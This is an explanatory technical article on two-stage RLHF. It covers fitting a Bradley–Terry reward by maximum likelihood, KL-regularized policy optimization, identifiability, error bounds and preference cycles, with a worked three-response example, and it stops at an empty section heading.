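# Two-stage RLHF: maximum-likelihood reward learning followed by entropy-regularized reinforcement learning

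## Language models, preference data and the two training stages

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgments of its output. It suits goals that people can recognize more easily than they can specify, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. For language models, people usually compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their choices by assigning a numerical score to any response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows pretraining into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning imitates example answers, preference fine-tuning (which RLHF dominates) uses comparisons, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned score with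 an automatic check, e.g. of a mathematical result.

Researchers had learned rewards from human rankings in small control problems before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network fitted to those picks supplied the reward, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximized it. About an hour of feedback was enough to train a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula. The reward network and the agent trained at the same time, with raters comparing new clips of the agent throughout, so this early method did not yet learn the reward first and the policy second.

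*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the procedure to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labelers chose the best of four continuations, and after 5,000 such choices people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. Models trained on 60,000 choices between summaries, however, mostly copied whole sentences from the article, possibly because some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the procedure to GPT-3 and a broad range of customer requests. Labelers preferred the output of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI then used the same methods, with small changes to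 data collection, for ChatGPT.

### A language model as a policy

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) given the text so far. Reinforcement learning describes a decision maker by its policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. Swamy (2025), in *The Information Geometry of RLHF*, a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, takes the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so the language model is a policy. The prompt is the initial state. Each transition only appends the chosen token, so the reachable states form a tree with the prompt at its root. Generation ends at a special end marker or at a maximum length.

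This is an unusually simple environment. In general the probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's reactions to them: a thermostat can switch on the heater, in Lambert's example, but physics determines how fast the room warms. When transitions only append, every factor for the environment equals 1. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁, …, y_T, what remains is

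π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

If a response consists of one word and the end marker, and the model gives the word probability 0.5 and the end marker after it probability 0.6, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

One can therefore treat the whole response as a single action. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, a reinforcement learning problem with a context (here the prompt), one action and one reward. The chain rule of probability also lets us go the other way, splitting any distribution over whole responses into a distribution for each next token. Choosing a whole response involves far more options than choosing a token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are roughly 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens, the length Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks. Nobody can list these or sum over them, so models generate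 token by token even when the mathematics is written in terms of whole responses.

The reward normally comes only at the end of the response, because people judge complete responses. As Swamy points out, the quality of a text is hard to break down into a sum of scores for its words. For example, a calculation can be correct until the last digit. In the setup of Ouyang and colleagues, the environment presents a prompt, the policy produces a response, the reward model scores it and the episode ends. *RL in Name Only* (2025) argues more generally that append-only transitions and a terminal reward together reduce the token-level process to a contextual bandit, including when a verifier supplies the reward.

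The token-level view still matters for the algorithms. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, call it an "interesting contradiction" that developers fit the reward as if for a bandit problem but then optimize the policy token by token, adding the learned score at the last token. The optimum is the same under either view, but in practice an algorithm that updates tokens has to divide credit for the final score among them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes one remedy, which spreads the score over the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights.

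### Demonstrations and the reference policy

A pretrained model continues text, and may well continue a question with more questions. Before collecting comparisons, developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning to get the model to produce responses worth comparing. They train it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers that people (or nowadays often other models) wrote. Training maximizes the sum of log π(y|x) over the demonstrations. This is the same next-token objective as in pretraining, except that developers usually count only the tokens of the answer.

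Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 training prompts for this step. Imitating demonstrations well was already a slightly different goal from pleasing readers. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first pass over the data, but the team trained for 16 passes because longer training improved both the reward model's scores and the ratings from people.

The reference policy, written π_ref, is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. In InstructGPT, this model generated most of the responses that labelers compared and supplied the initial weights for both the reward model and the policy. Later training kept the policy close to a fixed copy of it. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues used the pretrained model itself as the reference.

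### Preference data

A preference dataset consists of triples (x, y⁺, y⁻): a prompt, the response a person preferred and the response that person rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. The prompt asks for the name of the South African president. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, but the label does not record why. The reason may have been the name, the caution or just the length, and it would take many more comparisons to tell these apart. A preferred response can also be incorrect, because the rater only judges which of the two is better.

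A single comparison carries at most one bit of information, and a choice of the best of four responses carries at most two. A demonstration of 100 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary could in principle carry over 1,500 bits. Real text is far more predictable than that, but even at one bit per token the demonstration would carry a hundred times as much information as a comparison. Rankings provide somewhat more information than single comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, since the full ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits. When the team shuffled the pairs into one dataset as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted within a single pass.

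Preference labels are also noisy. The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The researchers in the GPT-2 study agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing among four options, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

Researchers collect comparisons mainly because they are cheap to collect and because people who could not write an excellent answer can often pick one out. Some properties, like tone or harmlessness, also have no single correct demonstration to imitate. Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to assign fine-grained scores consistently. In synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores, even though a score would seem to give more information per judgment.

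A small artificial dataset is enough to follow the whole procedure by hand. Suppose there is one prompt and only three possible responses, A, B and C, and that raters made 240 comparisons:

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90 | B won 60, A won 30 |
| B and C | 80 | C won 60, B won 20 |
| A and C | 70 | C won 60, A won 10 |

The reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it seldom produces C, the response raters like best. Unlike this example, real datasets contain many thousands of prompts and few repeated judgments of the same pair of responses, so a reward model has to generalize from one prompt to another.

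### Entropy and the two directions of KL divergence

Two quantities from information theory appear in everything that follows. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a policy π at prompt x,

H(π) = −Σ_y π(y|x) log π(y|x),

with natural logarithms. A policy that always gives the same response has entropy 0. Over three responses the maximum is log 3 ≈ 1.10, which belongs to the uniform distribution, and the reference policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has entropy 0.90.

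The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p, q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise, but it is not a distance in the ordinary sense because swapping the arguments changes the value. Take a target p that produces two outcomes equally often, and models q that increasingly neglect the second outcome:

| Model q | KL(p, q) | KL(q, p) |
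|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| (1, 0) | infinite | 0.69 |

KL(p, q) grows without limit as q's probability for an outcome that p produces approaches zero. It weights each outcome's log ratio by the outcome's probability under p, so an outcome that happens half the time under p has a weight of one half, however rarely q produces it. KL(q, p) takes its weights from q, so an outcome that q never produces adds nothing to the sum. If a model ignores half of this target, KL(q, p) is at most log 2 ≈ 0.69.

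KL(q, p) instead heavily penalizes a model for producing what the target excludes. If the target is (1, 0) and the model is (0.99, 0.01), KL(q, p) is infinite while KL(p, q) is only 0.01. KL(p, q), with the data or target first, is usually called the forward divergence, and KL(q, p) the reverse.

In the three-response example, a policy π that always answers C has KL(π, π_ref) = log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30, whereas KL(π_ref, π) is infinite because π never answers A or B. RLHF uses KL(π, π_ref) as its penalty. For longer responses, this equals the expected sum, over tokens sampled from π, of the log ratio of π's probability to π_ref's, so Ouyang and colleagues could apply the penalty token by token.

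### The decomposition

The procedure can now be stated in two sentences. First, find the reward model under which the observed comparisons are most probable. Then find the policy with the highest expected reward under that model, after a deduction for moving away from the reference policy. In symbols, with R the available class of reward models and Π the available class of policies:

**Stage 1:** r̂ = argmax over r in R of Σ_i log σ(r(x_i, y_i⁺) − r(x_i, y_i⁻))

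**Stage 2:** π̂ = argmax over π in Π of E_x[ E_{y∼π(·|x)} r̂(x, y) − β KL(π(·|x), π_ref(·|x)) ]

In these formulas, argmax means the member of the class that makes the expression largest, and E is an average. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}) turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning, as the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons assumes. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, stage 1 uses the 240 comparisons to give A, B and C a score each, and stage 2 combines those scores with the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to produce three new probabilities.

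Stage 1 needs human labels but no new text from the model. In stage 2, the model generates new responses to prompts, and the fitted reward scores them in place of human labelers. The 31,000 prompts that InstructGPT used for this stage came without any human judgments. The three-step recipe in Ouyang and colleagues begins with supervised fine-tuning, but the two-stage decomposition takes the resulting model, π_ref, as given.

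Practitioners had used both formulas for years. Swamy's lecture interpreted them together as maximum likelihood over reward models followed by entropy-regularized reinforcement learning over policies. Geometrically, stage 1 is a forward KL projection, which picks the reward model whose predicted choices are closest to the data. Stage 2 is a reverse KL projection, which picks the available policy closest to the soft-optimal policy for r̂. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) develops the same interpretation, at first with β = 1 and a plain entropy bonus H(π) in place of the KL penalty.

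Swamy and colleagues were puzzled that, in the evaluations they review, two-stage RLHF usually gives better models than Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO fits the policy directly to the preference comparisons in a single maximum-likelihood step. Those comparisons are the only source of information about what people want. Passing them through a reward model can lose some of that information but cannot add any, and sampling from the policy cannot add any either, so DPO would seem to be the more sensible design.

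## Fitting the reward model by maximum likelihood

A comparison records which response won but not by how much. Fitting a numerical reward therefore requires an assumption about how scores lead to choices. Nearly all RLHF work uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The model gives each response a reward and makes the probability of winning proportional to the exponential of that reward:

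P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = e^{r(x,y₁)} / (e^{r(x,y₁)} + e^{r(x,y₂)}) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^{r(x,y₁)} gives the second form. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time.

Under this model, the logarithm of the odds that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is the reward of y₁ minus the reward of y₂, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If the odds that people prefer B to A are 2 to 1, and the odds that they prefer C to B are 3 to 1, then the odds that they prefer C to A must be 6 to 1. Data on people's preferences can contradict this prediction.

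The formula also fixes the unit of reward, since one extra unit always multiplies the odds by e ≈ 2.72. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that all rewards could be divided by a temperature, which they set to 1. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature would leave every probability unchanged, so the scale of a fitted reward is partly a convention.

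Suppose that the labels are independent once we know which responses the raters saw. The probability of the whole dataset is then the product of the probabilities of the observed choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns maximization into minimization. The loss is

L(r) = −Σ_i log σ(r(x_i, y_i⁺) − r(x_i, y_i⁻)).

A comparison adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the loss if the model assigns the two responses equal reward. It adds 0.11 if the model assigned 90% probability to the response that was preferred, and 2.30 if it assigned 10%. The loss has no term for how the prompts and responses were generated, because their probability does not depend on r. Developers can therefore collect comparisons between responses from any mixture of models and use the same loss.

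### Logistic regression and forward KL

Logistic regression is the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numerical features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and applies σ. Suppose the reward is linear, r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), where φ(x,y) is a list of d features of the prompt and response and θ is a list of weights. The difference in reward is then θ·(φ(x,y⁺) − φ(x,y⁻)), and stage 1 is a logistic regression on differences between features. It has no constant term, because swapping the two responses must change the probability from p to 1 − p. The loss stays the same if a neural network replaces the linear function. Swamy describes a reward model as just a classifier that predicts which of two responses a rater will prefer.

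The same loss also explains why stage 1 is a forward KL projection. Suppose raters compare one particular pair n times, the first response wins a fraction p of these comparisons, and the model predicts q. The pair contributes

−n [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)] = n [H(p) + KL(p, q)],

where H(p) and KL(p, q) refer to the two-outcome distributions (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q). The entropy depends only on the raters. All that the fit can reduce is the KL term, which has the data as its first argument and counts each pair in proportion to its number of comparisons. This projection takes place among probabilities of winning. It does not compare distributions over texts, as the KL penalty of stage 2 does.

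Zhu and colleagues apply this identity in the limit of infinite data, where p is the true probability of winning. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the true reward makes every KL term zero, so it is a global minimum of the loss. The argument also holds for nonlinear rewards, but it does not guarantee that training finds this minimum.

### Why surprising comparisons move the reward most

Let Δ_i be the reward of the winner minus the reward of the loser in comparison i. The derivative of −log σ(Δ) is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so for a reward with parameters θ, gradient descent changes the parameters in the direction

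−∇L(θ) = Σ_i (1 − σ(Δ_i)) · (∇r(x_i, y_i⁺) − ∇r(x_i, y_i⁻)).

The first factor is the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. It weights the second factor, which is the direction that raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's. If the model gave the winner a 99% chance, the comparison has a weight of 0.01; if it gave the winner a 1% chance, the weight is 0.99. The reward therefore changes most on comparisons that the model confidently got wrong. The weight never exceeds 1, which limits the influence of any single mistaken label. But a mistaken label gets the same weight as a correct label to which the model gave the same probability.

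When raters judge a pair of responses n times, opposing votes partly cancel, and the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward difference is n(p − q), the first response's observed wins minus its predicted wins. If every response has its own free reward, the loss is at its minimum when each response's total predicted wins equal its total observed wins.

The second derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which is always positive. For linear rewards the loss is therefore convex, and any minimum that gradient descent finds is a global one, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks. The second derivative also measures how much information a comparison provides on average. It is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.01 for a pair with a 99% favourite. Liu, Shi and Sun derive from this that the comparisons worth collecting are those between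 responses with very different features and an uncertain outcome. An upset in a lopsided pair changes the reward a lot, but upsets are so rare that comparing such a pair provides little information on average.

### The three-response example

We can now fit the 240 comparisons of A, B and C. Set r̂(A) = 0. The odds of B against A are 60 to 30, which gives r̂(B) = ln 2. The odds of C against B are 60 to 20, so C's reward must be higher by ln 3, which gives r̂(C) = ln 2 + ln 3 = ln 6. The estimate is r̂ = (0, ln 2, ln 6) ≈ (0, 0.69, 1.79). So far we have not used the comparisons between A and C, but they fit as well:

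| Pair | Difference in r̂ | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2/3 | 60 of 90 |
| C against B | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 3/4 | 60 of 80 |
| C against A | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | 6/7 | 60 of 70 |

All three KL terms are zero, so no other reward can have a lower loss. The total loss is 131.0, compared with 166.4 when all three responses have the same reward. The remaining loss is the entropy of the raters' split votes, which does not depend on the reward.

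Gradient descent reaches the same answer. A won 40 comparisons in total, B won 80 and C won 120. With equal rewards, the model predicts 80, 85 and 75 wins, so the first step changes the rewards by (−40, −5, 45) times the step size. With a step size of 0.01, the rewards become (−0.40, −0.05, 0.45), and the next step changes them by about (−18, −3, 21) times the step size. Further steps converge to (−0.83, −0.14, 0.96), which has the same differences as (0, 0.69, 1.79).

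The fit is exact only because the observed odds satisfy 2 × 3 = 6, so two free reward differences can reproduce all three frequencies. Had C won just 50 of its 70 comparisons with A, the best estimate would have been about (0, 0.47, 1.27). Under that estimate, B beats A 61% of the time, C beats B 69% and C beats A 78%, whereas the observed figures would be 67%, 75% and 71%. The fit would match none of these frequencies, but it would still reproduce each response's total number of wins.

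### What comparisons cannot determine

The loss contains only differences between rewards for the same prompt. Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x changes none of these differences, so (100, 100.69, 101.79) fits the example exactly as well as (0, 0.69, 1.79). Because the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, a score of 5 for an answer to one question and 2 for an answer to another is no evidence that the first answer is better. In stage 2 the constant adds the same amount to the expected reward of every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best.

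One can fix the level by convention. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) requires the reward to average zero over a chosen calibration distribution of prompts and responses. With π_ref as the calibration distribution, the estimate in the example becomes (−0.39, 0.31, 1.40). With many prompts, this single condition still permits shifts that cancel out between prompts, and removing those would take one condition per prompt. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward as it is and subtracts the calibration average wherever a method would otherwise depend on the level. Both works need a convention because they study a method that adds the value of the best achievable policy to the loss, and that value rises and falls with the constant.

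Comparisons between answers to different prompts would supply the missing information. Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend easily to this kind of data. Standard preference datasets do not contain it, and people may not be able to make such comparisons consistently, such as judging whether a recipe is better than a proof.

A second ambiguity arises when no chain of comparisons connects two responses to the same prompt. If a chain does connect them, the data determine their relative reward even if raters never compared them directly. In the example, we could delete all 70 comparisons of A with C and still obtain ln 6 through B. If we also deleted the comparisons of B with C, the reward of C could be any number. Similarly, if raters compared A only with B, and two further responses D and E only with each other, the data would determine the reward difference within each pair but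 not whether A is better than D.

A dataset with one pair of responses per prompt consists entirely of such disconnected pairs. If every response had its own free reward, the fit would provide no information about a third response to any of the prompts. Shared features carry information from one comparison to another. For a linear reward, the feature differences in the dataset cover a direction if changing the weights in that direction changes the reward difference for some observed pair. Liu and colleagues note that only weights in covered directions are identifiable, and recommend interpreting a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it implies.

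### When one response always wins

Suppose C had won all 80 comparisons with B and all 70 with A. Raising the reward of C would always make these results more probable. The predicted probability of each win is 0.993 when C's reward is 5 higher than its opponent's, and 0.99995 when it is 10 higher. Because this probability approaches 1 but never reaches it, the loss keeps falling as C's reward rises, and no finite reward for C minimizes it. The estimated reward of B relative to A would still be ln 2.

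The same problem arises when one group of responses has won every comparison against the rest. Adding the same positive amount to every reward in that group leaves the probabilities of results within each group unchanged and makes every result between the groups more probable. A finite estimate that is unique up to an additive constant exists exactly when, for every way of splitting the responses into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once.

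Real preference data almost never meet this condition, because most pairs are judged only once, so the winner has won every time. Shared parameters help, because the same weights must account for many comparisons, some of which conflict. But if some setting of a linear model's weights ranks every training pair as the raters did, each doubling of those weights makes every label more probable. A large network can often match the raters' ranking on all its training pairs.

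In practice, the rewards stay finite for reasons outside the likelihood. Zhu and colleagues search only among weights whose norm is at most a constant B. Developers can also penalize large weights or stop training early. Stopping early works because the lead grows slowly. The gradient weight of a correctly predicted comparison is 0.0067 at a lead of 5 and 0.000045 at a lead of 10, and each additional unit of lead takes roughly e times as many steps as the one before. With early stopping, the training schedule rather than the raters determines whether a response that always wins ends up 6 or 8 units ahead, though the difference can affect how far stage 2 moves the policy.

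### From language model to reward model

The usual reward model is a language model with a different last layer. A language model converts the text so far into a long vector, its hidden state, and the output layer converts this vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace the output layer with one that computes a single number, η·φ(x,y), where η is a vector of new weights. The features φ(x,y) are typically the hidden state at the end of the response, because the network has processed the whole text only at that point.

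The new scalar layer has one weight for each entry in the hidden state. According to Liu and colleagues, the hidden state has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2, 8,192 in LLaMA 70B and 12,288 in GPT-3. For the smallest GPT-2, the scalar layer therefore has 768 weights, compared with 38.6 million in the original output layer. Nearly everything else in the reward model comes from the earlier training, so a limited number of comparisons can be enough to fit such a large network.

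The reward model scores the preferred and rejected responses separately, and only the training loss combines the two scores. Stage 2 depends on this design because it has to score individual new responses that raters have not compared. A classifier that took both responses as input could predict preferences that separate scores cannot represent, but it would not directly supply a reward.

If developers trained only the new layer, stage 1 would be the logistic regression described above, with fixed features. They usually train the entire network instead, so the features change during the fit and the loss is no longer convex. Most of the statistical theory assumes fixed features.

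### How quickly the error shrinks

Zhu and colleagues analyze the linear case. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds with a true reward θ*·φ(x,y), that the features have norm at most L, and that both the true weights θ* and the estimate θ̂ have norm at most B. Let x_i be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, and collect these differences in the matrix

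S = (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ.

The error is measured in a norm that depends on the data, ‖v‖_S = √(vᵀSv). For v = θ̂ − θ*, this is the root-mean-square error in the difference in reward, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{S+λI} ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²),

where C is a universal constant, λ is any positive number and I is the identity matrix. If the comparisons cover every direction that matters, one can set λ = 0, and the error falls in proportion to √(d/n). Halving it takes four times as many comparisons. A model with twice as many features needs twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy. No estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

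The proof uses three facts. The loss has curvature of at least γ in the directions that the data cover. Its gradient at the true weights is an average of n independent errors with mean zero, so the gradient's size is about √(d/n). The estimate minimizes the loss, so its loss cannot be higher than that of the true weights. An error of size e in the estimate adds at least γe² to the loss through the curvature, and the gradient can reduce the loss by at most about e√(d/n). The reduction must be at least as large as the increase, so e cannot be much larger than √(d/n)/γ.

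The constant γ can make the bound very weak. It is the smallest possible value of σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), and it shrinks exponentially as the range of permitted rewards grows. The lemma gives γ as 1/(2 + e^{−LB} + e^{LB}), but the exponents should be ±2LB, as in the proof, because two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB. The factor 1/γ is about 10 if rewards can differ by at most 2, and about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. These are worst-case values, for a dataset in which every comparison is as lopsided as the reward limits allow. Real datasets contain many closer comparisons.

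For nonlinear rewards, the bound of Zhu and colleagues has an extra term that depends on how strongly the reward function curves in its parameters. This term does not vanish with more data, and they leave open how to remove it. A different constant remains when the fitted reward is linear but the true one is not. For RLHF, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derive bounds with the same √(d/n) term plus an error from the best linear approximation, which persists however many comparisons one collects.

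The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the responses, then the best of the rest, and so on. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimated reward converges to the true reward whether one fits whole rankings or splits them into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Fitting whole rankings gives an estimate with lower variance in large samples, because the pairwise loss treats overlapping pairs as if they were independent.

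### Accuracy on the compared pairs and elsewhere

Since the norm averages over the pairs in the dataset, it can be small even when the reward is badly wrong for other pairs. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses, here called D, E, F and G. Two features matter, and their true weights are −1 and 0.1. Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between D and E and only one is between E and F. E is worse than F by a full unit, but it still wins that one comparison with probability 0.27. The table shows the estimate when this happens and n is large:

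| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| E | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| F | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| G | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

D and E differ only in the second feature, so thousands of comparisons between them determine its weight precisely. The first weight depends on a single comparison. Because E won that comparison, the likelihood keeps increasing as this weight grows, and only the bound on the norm (B = 2 in the example) limits the weight to about 1.4. The estimated reward ranks the two worst responses highest.

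This failure adds little to the error in the norm that the guarantee uses. With n = 10,000, the first weight is off by about 2.4, but it affects only one comparison in 10,000, so it adds 0.024 to the root-mean-square error. A test set with the same mix of pairs would not reveal the problem either. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that accuracy on held-out comparisons is insufficient, because a trained policy can produce responses that were rare or absent when raters made their comparisons.

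If S has an inverse, the error in the relative reward of two responses whose features differ by v is at most ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_S · √(vᵀS⁻¹v). The first factor is the error on the compared pairs, and the second is large when the dataset contains little variation in the direction v. Nika and colleagues summarize coverage by the largest value of the second factor over all directions of length 1, with λI added to S to guarantee an inverse. In the four-response example, the second factor for E and F is √n, which cancels the 1/√n in the guarantee, so more comparisons of D with E never help.

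Comparing E with F more often would help. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair with the largest √(vᵀ(S+λI)⁻¹v) for the next comparison, so that raters judge what the earlier data covered worst. The methods that Liu and colleagues review include designs that choose a whole batch of comparisons to maximize the determinant of the total information matrix. For neural networks, these methods use a local approximation to the reward model, and researchers have not fully studied its accuracy.

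### Confidence intervals and what remains open

Classical theory also gives an error bar for each fitted difference. In large samples the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true value, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the total information. In the running example, a pair with n comparisons and win probability q contributes nq(1 − q) to the information. This is 20 for A and B, 15 for B and C, and 8.6 for A and C. The last pair contributes the least despite its 70 comparisons because its outcomes are lopsided.

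Combining all three pairs gives a standard error of 0.20 for B's lead over A and 0.24 for C's lead over A. The 95% interval for C's lead over A is 1.32 to 2.27, so C would beat A between 79% and 91% of the time. The 70 direct comparisons between A and C would give a standard error of 0.34 on their own. The comparisons with B contribute exactly as much information about C's lead over A as the direct ones do, because the variance of the estimate through B, 1/20 + 1/15, equals the variance of the direct estimate, 1/8.57.

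These intervals assume a fixed set of items and independent comparisons. Liu and colleagues explain that RLHF is harder because the quantity of interest is a function over all prompts and responses, developers often choose new comparisons based on earlier results, and raters differ from one another. They cite initial guarantees for reward differences in nonconvex models, but consider valid inference under all these complications a largely open problem.

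Standard RLHF does not use such intervals. It passes a single fitted function r̂ to stage 2, which treats a reward based on thousands of comparisons the same as one based on a guess. Chen and colleagues call this neglect of uncertainty a major caveat of the standard framework, since accounting for uncertainty has been essential to the success of other kinds of reinforcement learning.

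## What the fitted reward means when people disagree

A single reward fits the 240 comparisons in the running example exactly. Suppose instead that raters compared each pair 90 times, and that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A 60 times each. No reward can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Each response won 90 of its 180 comparisons, as equal rewards predict, so equal rewards minimize the Bradley–Terry loss. The fitted model therefore gives each response a 50% chance of winning any comparison, although raters preferred one response in each pair by two to one.

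In stage 2, every policy then has the same expected reward. Only the KL penalty distinguishes between policies, and it is zero at the reference policy, so training returns the reference policy, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), as it would if the raters had chosen by coin toss.

A cycle like this can arise even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox of voting theory.

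### When one reward can fit the comparisons

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test for whether a Bradley–Terry reward can fit all the choice probabilities. It can if and only if, around every cycle of responses, the log odds that each response beats the next sum to zero. The sum is ln 2 + ln 3 − ln 6 = 0 in the running example and 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08 in the cycle above.

The test can fail even when the majorities do not form a cycle. In the variant of the running example where C won only 50 of its 70 comparisons with A, the sum is ln 2 + ln 3 − ln 2.5 ≈ 0.88. A reward can still rank C above B and B above A, as the majorities do, but it cannot reproduce the three frequencies. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) considers only the order, and proves that a reward can represent the majority preferences unless they contain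 a cycle. It also proves that, with three or more labelers who rank responses at random according to a Luce model, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. These cycles come from counting the votes of a small panel. They are not evidence against Bradley–Terry, because the pairwise probabilities of a Luce model satisfy it exactly.

Data can also fit a reward perfectly without reflecting considered preferences, for example when people consistently choose familiar formats or concise answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry holds whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The reward is then log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)). If a developer labels every answer from a strong model as preferred to every answer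 from a weak one, the data fit perfectly, but the reward measures only how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given text.

### How the choice of comparisons changes the reward

When the Bradley–Terry model holds, it does not matter which pairs raters see most often. With ten times as many comparisons of A and B and the same share of wins, the running example would still give (0, ln 2, ln 6). The cycle behaves differently. Suppose raters compare A and B 900 times and each of the other pairs 90 times, still with two-to-one majorities:

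| Pair | Comparisons | Observed | Predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 900 | 67% | 64% |
| B against C | 90 | 67% | 43% |
| C against A | 90 | 67% | 43% |

The fitted rewards are now about 0.29 for A, 0 for C and −0.29 for B, so stage 2 will favour A. If raters had compared B and C most often, B would have had the highest reward, and if they had compared C and A most often, C would have. Whoever chooses which pairs raters compare most often can therefore determine which option stage 2 favours, even if the raters' opinions stay the same.

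This is because the loss weights each pair's KL term by its number of comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, maximum likelihood with unlimited data finds the closest available reward model in this weighted forward KL. If some reward makes every term zero, the weights don't affect the fit. Otherwise, the fit is more accurate for common pairs than for rare ones.

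In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), the compared responses are independent samples from a policy. The fitted reward then reproduces each response's average probability of beating a sample from that policy. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, another policy that can produce the same responses will lead to a different reward. For instance, a policy that produces A and B ten times as often as C would on average give the 900–90–90 split. A developer who collects new comparisons of responses from an updated policy can therefore get a different reward from the same raters.

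One correction is to weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's frequency, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) does for votes between language models. In the cycle, this would make the rewards equal again. The weighting is harder to apply to ordinary preference data, where most pairs of responses occur only once.

### Pooled raters and Borda count

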